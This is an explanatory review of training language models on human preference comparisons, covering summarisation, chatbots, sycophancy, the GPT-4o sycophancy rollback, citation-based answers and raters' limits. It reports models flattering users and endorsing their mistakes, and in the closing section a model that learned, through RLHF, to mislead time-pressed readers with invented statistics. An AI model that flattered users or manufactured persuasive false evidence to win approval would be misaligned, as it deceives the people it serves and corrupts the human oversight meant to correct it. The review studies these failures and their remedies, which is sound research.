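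The more recent *LLM-ReSum* (2026) also screened its evaluators, who had to reach a kappa above 0.70 on practice tasks before they compared first drafts of summaries with revised versions. Their agreement in the study was 0.784 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Screened raters should agree more than unscreened ones, so we can't assume ordinary raters would reach the same level.

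### What 64,832 comparisons achieved

Stiennon and colleagues first trained GPT-3-style models to imitate the summaries Reddit users had written for their own posts. They then fitted a reward model to the raters' comparisons, eventually 64,832 of them, and trained the policy against that reward model with a KL penalty.

Raters preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation. With 6.7 billion parameters, the model trained on comparisons was preferred about 70% of the time. Raters also gave 45% of its summaries a perfect 7 for overall quality, against 23% for the Reddit users' summaries and 20% for those of the imitation model of the same size. The improvement was largest in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included.

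Better coverage came partly from longer summaries. Raters tended to prefer them, and the models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To separate length from quality, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted raters' choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. Setting the lengths equal in the regression reduced the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate from about 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the imitation model of the same size.

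If 48 tokens are available, readers may want a summary to use all of them to include more of the post. Correcting for length still matters because a developer could get the improvement that comes from length by asking for longer summaries, without collecting any comparisons.

Without further training, the models then summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

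| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.7B model, imitation of Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, comparisons of Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitation of news highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written news highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger model trained on news highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

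The model trained on Reddit comparisons nearly matched a same-sized model trained on news, even though its summaries were little more than half as long. So it learned something about summarising from the comparisons that wasn't specific to relationship advice, the subject of about two thirds of the Reddit posts. OpenAI also says that the model beats the human-written highlights after adjusting for length. This claim is an extrapolation, because the model's summaries averaged 175 characters and rarely came near 314.

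Nothing in the table beats copying the article's first three sentences. This time the raters had reasons beyond taking a shortcut. The researchers reviewed 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which raters scored the copied sentences at least three points above the highlights. In 13 of those, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites write highlights for people who can already see the headline, so the highlights make poor summaries on their own. The 2019 raters' preference for copied news was probably partly justified too.

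### ROUGE as a rival signal

ROUGE was a poor guide to which summaries people liked. Developers could have trained the model to get a high ROUGE score instead of using raters, which takes little effort once human-written summaries exist. But when raters compared pairs of summaries from the imitation models, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. Measuring how much of each summary was copied word for word from the post predicted their choices about as well.

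ROUGE, which measures word overlap, became a less reliable guide to quality as the summaries improved. On pairs from the model trained on human comparisons, its agreement with raters fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with them 62% of the time. Good summaries of a post may differ mainly in emphasis and small details, which word overlap captures poorly.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested each score as a target for optimisation. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. The summaries stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, when chosen by ROUGE than when chosen by a reward model, although optimising too hard for a reward model's score also eventually makes summaries worse.

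The reward model was sensitive to details that ROUGE tends to miss. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. The researchers also had raters make small edits to improve summaries. The reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

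### The missing demonstrations

Stiennon and colleagues say they did not compare their method with an equally expensive set of demonstrations. The human comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, while the imitation models learned from summaries by unpaid Reddit users who had no instructions. The experiment therefore changed both the kind of signal and the standard of the people who supplied it.

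If a rater needs 4 minutes to read a post and compare two summaries, and 6.5 minutes to read it and write one, the time for 64,832 comparisons would be enough for trained writers to write about 40,000 summaries. The real times may have been shorter, but the result depends only on their ratio.

Training on those better summaries might well have produced a better model, because the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model already earned a perfect score almost as often as the Reddit summaries it had learned from (20% against 23%).

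Wu and colleagues, by contrast, paid people to write summaries of book passages, and they report that reinforcement learning from comparisons scaled better than imitation on those passages. This makes it less likely that the 2020 gain came entirely from replacing bad examples with good raters, though it doesn't show how much of the gain on Reddit posts would have remained with better examples.

The evaluation also favoured the trained model, because the raters shared the standard it had learned to satisfy, while the Reddit users had never seen that standard. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in their own work that a model can score well with a group of raters by learning their quirks. In 2020, the researchers agreed with the raters on 73% of the final comparisons, so the preference wasn't just a quirk of the raters, but the researchers had taught them that standard. The experiment shows that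 comparisons can move a model towards a standard its developers have defined. It is still unclear whether they do so more cheaply than good demonstrations.

### Should developers keep only the clear cases?

Raters agree on around 73% of pairs, but the pairs they disagree on are still worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues tried several ways of filtering their data, and most made the reward model less accurate. Judgements that raters were unsure about still helped, though less than confident ones.

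Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this with the same comparisons. They made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, pairs chosen to cover a range of agreement levels, and a random sample. The reward model trained on the range of agreement levels best predicted raters' choices on new pairs, and the one trained on the low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

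Raters agree most when one summary is obviously worse, such as a garbled one, but these pairs teach the reward model little about choosing between two decent summaries. Pairs that split raters evenly give almost no information about which summary is better, so the model needs some pairs on which most but not all raters agree.

They also compared each reward model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Consistency means the summary's facts match the source.

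| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-2 (no training) | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The reward model that best predicted raters' choices was worse at judging factual consistency than ROUGE-2, which only counts shared pairs of words. A developer who picked a reward model by how well it predicted raters' choices could therefore end up with one that is poor at detecting made-up facts. I wouldn't put too much weight on the exact figure, since each model was trained on only 2,000 pairs and the random sample, which also mixes easy and hard pairs, reached 0.69.

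 They report that the spread also led to better summaries when they trained a policy against the reward model.

The interface that raters use can change how often they agree. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six trained raters who had spent at least six months judging summaries. In the old interface, raters picked the best of five summaries. In the new one, they could highlight a word to see everywhere it appeared in the article and the summaries, and they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked.

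Average agreement on the top choice fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46 when raters moved to a new interface and began ranking several summaries instead of picking one. It recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 texts, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. Ranking is also harder than picking one summary, and because the task and the interface changed together, we can't tell from the study which mattered more. All six raters told their employer that highlighting was useful, but one never used it. The new interface also recorded how often raters changed their top choice, which was related to how much they agreed. Developers could use these changes to find difficult pairs without paying several people to judge each one.

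### When the source is a whole book

Comparing summaries is much harder when raters can't read the source quickly. To judge two summaries of a novel, a rater would have to spend hours reading it first. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data this way would cost over 50 times more per judgement or demonstration than with their method, which splits the book into parts.

A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of those summaries, and repeats the process until one summary covers the whole book. At each level, raters compare two summaries of the text the model was asked to summarise, so they never need to read the whole book. That text is a passage of the book at the lowest level and a set of shorter summaries at higher levels. The model is also given earlier summaries from the same level as context for what has happened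 so far.

This keeps each comparison short, but raters at the higher levels have to trust the summaries below. If a passage summary names the wrong person as the victim of a drowning, a rater comparing two summaries at the next level sees that summary rather than the passage, and will mark down the one that names the right person. Anyone who suspects an error can check the fact against the original passage, but an omission is harder to trace because nothing in the summary points to what is missing. A detail that seems minor in chapter 2 may turn out to matter in chapter 30, after the model has dropped it.

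The results fit this concern. The summaries included important events but often left out important details or failed to grasp the wider context, and only about 5% of books got a summary as good as a human-written one. The method isn't the only cause, since the models of 2021 were much weaker than current ones. Current models can read a whole book at once, but the rater still has just as much to read.

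### Details that raters miss

Raters can overlook a false detail in a fluent summary, even when the source is short. This matters more now that models rarely write the garbled sentences that made many early comparisons easy.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters ranked one human-written summary and five by language models without knowing which was which. Depending on the model, they preferred the human summary 66% to 90% of the time. In the 2020 result, which seems to contradict this, the models were compared with Reddit users' notes on their own posts. When the 2026 study used newly written human summaries, people's lead in informativeness and faithfulness to the source grew on every dataset.

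Raters also scored each summary from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 lower than the GPT and Claude models' on coherence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* suggests that earlier studies, which asked only for an overall preference, often found models as good as people because smooth writing made up for weaker content. In this study, though, the overall rankings also favoured people, so raters can evidently give content more weight than style. Scoring faithfulness separately may have encouraged this.

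Finding the exact errors is harder. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked the stretches of text they thought were wrong. The F1 score for overlap between the groups, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the texts and the counting method. Both groups marked a similar number of errors, about 150 to 175 in each set, so they disagreed mostly about where the errors were. The language models in the study agreed with the human groups even less than the groups agreed with each other.

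Checking one sentence at a time makes it harder to skip over a detail. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), whose subtitle describes human faithfulness annotations as "not locally faithful", an annotator marked each of 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful, unfaithful or unclear, without seeing the existing labels. Qwen3-32B, an open model used as a judge, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. A developer could use such a check to reject unfaithful summaries first, and then ask raters to compare the rest.

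## How well do comparisons work for chatbots?

A rater can check a summary against its source, but most requests to a chatbot have neither a source nor an answer key. One sample prompt from Ouyang and colleagues is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The person asking probably couldn't say in advance what a good list would contain, but if shown two lists, they would notice if one contained only platitudes and the other an idea worth trying.

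*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant trained at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers chose conversation because they expected human feedback to help most where people can easily say which answer they like but would struggle to turn their reasons into a rule for a program. Conversation is also familiar to everyone, and almost any task involving text can be done through it.

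Standard tasks that a program can score were a poor substitute for the contractors' demonstrations. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts OpenAI's customers sent, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both collections of standard language tasks. Raters preferred these models to one trained on the contractors' 13,000 demonstrations only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively. They preferred InstructGPT, which also learned from comparisons, to the same demonstration-trained model 73% of the time. Suitable demonstrations therefore accounted for much of the improvement, and comparisons added more.

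### Early results from OpenAI and Anthropic

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

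New raters who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as the original raters did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the original raters did, although they hadn't taken a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The raters evidently shared some idea of a good reply, but they all came from the same suppliers, so these results don't show much about how far the public shares it.

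Most of OpenAI's raters judged replies to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people wanted. Anthropic's raters wrote the messages themselves. At each turn, they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant. They selected raters for the quality of their writing instead of their agreement with the researchers, hoping that varied data would make up for less careful checking. Researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time, whereas the trained raters in OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks differ and Bai and colleagues suspect that their sample of about 320 pairs was poor.

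Despite this noise, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, probably because fitting one model to many thousands of choices averaged out some individual mistakes. Raters preferred the final assistant's replies to professional writers' replies about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn that this test may not represent real use.

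### What one choice hides

Suppose someone asks for comments on a resignation letter that gives the wrong notice period. One reply is warm and detailed but misses the mistake, and the other is curt but points it out. A rater who picks the warm reply doesn't record why. From many such choices, the reward model learns how much warmth makes up for a missed error, although nobody decided what that trade-off should be.

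Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more directly. A good plan is the most helpful reply to someone who wants to rob a bank, but a refusal is the most harmless reply to that and almost any other request. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for the two qualities. Reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, while those trained on both learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and polite refusals of harmful requests. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, the assistant trained on both kinds of data was significantly more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

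Separating helpfulness from harmlessness created a new problem. When collecting harmlessness data, raters tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which then became part of the conversation. This helped find bad behaviour, but the conversations kept getting worse, so they contained few examples of a model recovering from a bad start. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend having raters choose the better reply instead.

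OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first when they produced InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a different trade-off from the one the developers cared about most. OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether a reply was "potentially harmful", because the answer depended too much on guesses about how people would use the reply.

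Style affects choices too. On Arena, a public website, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In 2024, the site's operators added reply length and formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the Bradley–Terry model behind the rankings. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, some small models such as GPT-4o mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. As with summaries, some of the extra length may have been useful.

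People also vote before anyone knows how the advice will turn out. Someone who asks how to handle a quarrel with a sister can say at once which reply feels better, but may need weeks to find out whether it helps. InstructGPT's training treated each prompt as a complete task that ended after one reply. Anthropic's raters saw whole conversations but still judged each reply as it appeared.

These two judgements can conflict. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which chatbots that affirmed users made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Users still rated those chatbots as higher quality and trusted them more.

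### When users want different things

Raters sometimes disagree because the request is ambiguous. If someone types "tell me about jaguars", one rater may expect the animal and another the car. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements between raters into four broad classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and rating errors. Most of the disagreements had causes other than error, so more careful raters would not remove them.

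The PRISM dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers study how preferences vary between people. It links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of replies in about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. Because participants chose what to talk about, differences between groups can reflect their topics as well as their tastes.

A company that offers everyone the same chatbot has to settle these differences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) concedes that a single default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week. The company planned to let users choose among several personalities, which could settle differences over tone but doesn't help when a user wants the chatbot to agree with something false.

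### How training increases sycophancy

The characteristic failure of chatbots trained on preferences is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. If a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does, a sycophantic chatbot wrongly says they are basically right.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a small bias among raters can grow during training. They divide the possible replies to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. If raters tend to prefer agreement, the reward model gives agreeing replies a higher average score. Training then makes high-scoring replies more common, so the chatbot agrees with mistaken users more often.

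The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how large the effect can be. If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(reward gap / β)

where the reward gap is the agreeing score minus the correcting score. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time. A gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time, and a gap of −0.5 means that they choose the correction 62% of the time.

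| KL penalty | Agreement after training, gap of 0.5 | Agreement after training, gap of −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 5 | 22% | 18% |
| β = 1 | 29% | 13% |
| β = 0.2 | 75% | 2% |

With a weak penalty, a 62% preference among raters for agreement produces a model that agrees with mistaken users 75% of the time. The same training nearly eliminates sycophancy if raters lean slightly the other way. It has little effect if the reference model almost never agrees with mistaken users. Even at β = 0.2, a rate of 0.1% rises only to about 1.2%.

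Real replies of each kind vary in score, so the kind with the higher average is sure to become more common only when the KL penalty is strong. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, so it becomes slightly more common at β = 5. At β = 1 it becomes less common, because training favours the few excellent corrections.

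Counting raters' votes can also be misleading. Suppose 90% of the replies that agree with a user beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are absurd flattery that wins 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is lower than that of corrections, because the Bradley–Terry model gives a very low score to replies that win 1% of the time.

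Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because a supportive reply seems kinder, even to a rater who knows it is wrong. Raters may also share the user's mistake. If that is common, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Anthropic's raters did both in 2022, as do ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button, whereas most of OpenAI's contractors judged replies to other people's prompts. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture and didn't test it.

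### How often agreement scores higher

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used questions from existing trivia and misconception tests, with a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

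Replies that agreed with a user's mistake had a higher average score than corrections for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so human preferences don't always reward sycophancy. But training a chatbot on these scores would still reward it for endorsing a large minority of users' mistakes.

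The two sets of replies may differ in more than how much they agree with the user. Instructions to support the user could produce more confident or encouraging writing, and the researchers didn't control for length or emotional tone. Some of the measured preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for the way those replies were written.

Next, they sampled several replies to each prompt from a different language model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. We'd expect this because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the replies. Evidence from actual training is more useful. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version before PPO, but this was only one pair of models, both much smaller than commercial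 chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use customer feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is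 unknown how much the thumbs data contributed.

A thumbs-up rates a single reply rather than comparing two, but comparisons didn't reveal the update's sycophancy either. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small group of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how much they use the model, and which replies they choose side by side. These results suggested that people liked the update. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

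Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because the user data was positive, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

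OpenAI had used users' preferences both to train the model and to test it, so a bias towards agreement could raise its score in both. OpenAI's immediate remedy was to go back to the old model. It also said it would test for sycophancy before future releases, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user data looks good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It gave no figures for how much these measures reduced sycophancy.

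### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

Developers can tell raters not to reward agreement for its own sake. Anthropic gave its raters a similar instruction, that "lying isn't helpful", and Bai and colleagues think it explains why their models became somewhat more honest. But raters often preferred replies with broken links, which they could have caught with one click. Instructions like this help only if raters check the replies, and many false statements are harder to check than a link. Bai and colleagues didn't measure how much the instruction reduced sycophancy.

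Another approach, proposed by Shapira and colleagues, is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. If all agreeing replies score 0.5 higher than all corrections, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage, and training makes the model neither more nor less sycophantic. They prove that the penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty also requires reliably detecting agreement with false beliefs, which is difficult when a user only hints at an opinion or a reply endorses it by leaving something out.

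Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in personal advice, where there may be no false belief to detect, by having the model consider other people affected by the user's actions. For example, a user might ask whether they can let an AI write their reviews of conference papers. The model lists people with a stake in the answer and keeps three, such as the papers' authors, the conference organiser responsible for the reviews and the user's partner. It then writes ten replies, some from those people's points of view.

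A fixed copy of the model, rather than human raters, predicts whether the user and each of the three people would accept or veto each reply. Each training pair has a preferred reply that everyone would accept and a rejected reply that at least one person would veto. The model then trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on four datasets. The target for every measure in the table is zero.

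| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General advice | Difference from how often people endorse the user's action | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Stated plans to cause harm | Replies endorsing the plan | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Quarrels in which Reddit users blamed the poster | Replies siding with the poster | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One quarrel told by each side in turn | Pairs in which the model cleared both sides | 62.9% | 26.6% |

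These are large reductions, but the trained model still sided with about a third of the people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. It also more often blamed people whom Reddit users had cleared. Adding "Be critical" to the prompt worked surprisingly well, though not as well as training.

The percentages for advice and harmful plans leave out replies that took no clear position. Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, took a clear position on 16% of harmful plans before training and 86% afterwards. Much of the change therefore came from criticising plans that it would previously have said nothing about. That may be an improvement, since a user can take silence as approval. When the researchers instead trained a model towards neutral replies, it often accepted users' accounts of the situation and validated their feelings, even when they described harming someone.

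Training with the simulated people led some models to answer as if they were one of the people in the quarrel, hurt feelings included. An extra round of training on replies in an assistant's voice fixed this.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each dataset, and a language model judged the results, so it is unclear how well the method would work across ordinary conversations. They also didn't test whether users liked the new replies or benefited from them. If users still rate flattering chatbots more highly, a developer who chose between the old and new models by user votes could keep the sycophantic one.

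## Can raters tell which answer to a question is right?

Raters can reasonably disagree about which of two replies gives better advice about a quarrel. But if two replies give different dates for the opening of a bridge, at least one is wrong, and a rater who prefers a wrong date to the right one has made a mistake.

The risk of such mistakes depends on what raters know and what they can check. Most raters know how many days February has in a leap year. Few know when a particular bridge opened, but they could find the date in an encyclopedia entry shown next to the two answers. Most couldn't work out whether an obscure tax rule covers a particular inheritance, even with the law in front of them. Comparison is sound when raters know the answer and workable when they can check it against a source. When they can do neither, training on their choices may push the model towards wrong answers.

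Raters don't have to be right every time, but training can amplify a small tendency to pick right or wrong answers. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and raters pick the correct answer 60% of the time, the formula used for sycophancy gives an accuracy of 88% after training with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.2). If raters pick it 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 12%. Random mistakes only weaken the signal, by moving raters' accuracy closer to 50%. Mistakes that raters share, such as a common misconception or trust in a confident tone, can take raters' accuracy below 50%, and collecting more judgements doesn't correct them.

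### When raters know the answer

Raters who know the answer to a question will rarely choose a wrong answer over a right one. But they can also write the answer down once, and a program can check any number of outputs against it. Raters' comparisons are more useful when both answers are correct. If someone asks how long February is in a leap year, "29 days" and a paragraph that also explains why leap years exist are both right, and the better one depends on what the person wanted.

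### Giving raters the evidence

Some raters won't know the answers to most interesting questions. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to help raters compare answers to harder questions by having the model show its evidence.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and copy extracts from pages. It then wrote a paragraph-long answer that cited those extracts. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

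Raters judged whether an answer's claims were supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed them up or they were common knowledge. They didn't have to find out whether the answer was true, because Nakano and colleagues thought that asking raters to do their own research would be difficult and subjective. In the full procedure, raters assessed how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the evidence supported each claim, and then chose the better answer, but only the final choice was used in training.

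Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. The rate was about the same for summaries of Reddit posts, so the references seem to have made these questions reasonably easy to judge. The judgements were still expensive, because each comparison took about 10 minutes and most of the raters had a university degree. Writing a demonstration took about 15 minutes.

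The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. Raters preferred these answers to those of the people who had written the demonstrations 56% of the time, and to single answers from the same model 68% of the time.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) made the evidence easier to check. Their model, GopherCite, attached one quotation to each answer, and the software let it quote only text that appeared word for word in the source. Before choosing between two answers, raters said whether each was "plausible" (a reasonable reply to the question) and "supported" (the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true).

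Raters paid attention to the quotations. When the researchers paired correct answers with random sentences from the relevant Wikipedia article, only 3.5% passed both tests, compared with 83.5% when they used the proper passages. GopherCite's best results were 80% on short factual questions and 67% on questions from ELI5.

GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model gave its best attempt a low score. Declining 30% of questions raised the pass rates on the rest to about 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues had trained the reward model to predict raters' yes-or-no judgements as well as their comparisons. A single cut-off score might not have worked if they had used comparisons alone.

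*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) extended the method to a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow. Raters chose among four replies, two with evidence from a web search and two without, so their choices also taught Sparrow when evidence was useful. Sparrow agreed with raters about 90% of the time on whether a reply needed evidence. Raters could also mark all four replies as poor, and training then pushed those replies' scores below zero. This recovered some of the information about absolute quality that comparisons leave out.

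Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence to be both supported and plausible. The researchers separately fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations and found around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They warned that it was easy to find questions Sparrow got wrong.

### Supported but false

The two figures for Sparrow are close, but an answer can be supported by a quotation and still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract false answers because of common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible. When raters saw lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotations, they judged only 22.4% of its answers truthful.

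When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest they could tell that such answers weren't literally true, but they marked them as supported anyway. The format made GopherCite's mistake more likely, because it had to quote a source and it is hard to find a web page saying that Red Bull doesn't give people wings.

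WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. One possible reason is that Nakano and colleagues told WebGPT's raters to consider whether sources were trustworthy, whereas GopherCite used whatever Google returned. The two teams tested their models differently, so the treatment of sources may not explain the whole gap. WebGPT still made bad mistakes, such as citing an unreliable source for the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

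An answer can quote a reliable source accurately and still be false. A rater who sees one study linking a food to an illness can't tell that five others found no link. Raters will then prefer whichever answer has the most convincing extract, and training will teach the model to look for such extracts. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this, since WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. Both teams suggested having a second model search for evidence against the answer.

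Raters can miss a mistake in an answer even when the evidence cited for it is good. WebGPT's false statements were typically errors in paraphrasing or combining its sources. Nakano and colleagues didn't directly measure how often WebGPT made these errors, because raters found subtle ones hard to spot.

### When raters don't have time to check

A source doesn't help raters much if they have no time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on preferences and then had people judge its answers under time pressure.

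The experiment used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. For each question, a small open model, Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already established which answer was correct.

The researchers trained the model with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments on this kind of task, and the other on visitors' votes on the Arena website. They then hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers to 250 questions. The readers had three minutes for each answer and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They could see the passage, but reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 16 minutes.

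| Reward model | Correct answers | Readers' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on this kind of task | almost no change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Trained on Arena votes | almost no change | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall, readers accepted the trained model's answers more often, by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

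An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. If three raters made independent errors at that rate on every question, their majority would be wrong about 63% of the time. Adding raters helped with summaries because each rater was right more often than not, but here it would make the majority less accurate.

Training made the model's arguments more convincing. The original model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes obvious. The trained model kept to one position and invented better evidence. In one case it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, so they hadn't simply become careless.

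Wen and colleagues also trained a model directly on whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward models caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment may exaggerate the danger for current models. Llama 2 was designed to handle 4,096 tokens, fewer than the average passage contains, so the model may often have argued without seeing the whole text. A model that can't easily find better answers can still raise its score by writing more persuasive arguments. The readers also judged one answer at a time. Seeing arguments for both sides might have helped them, though they could also have chosen a wrong answer because its argument was more persuasive.

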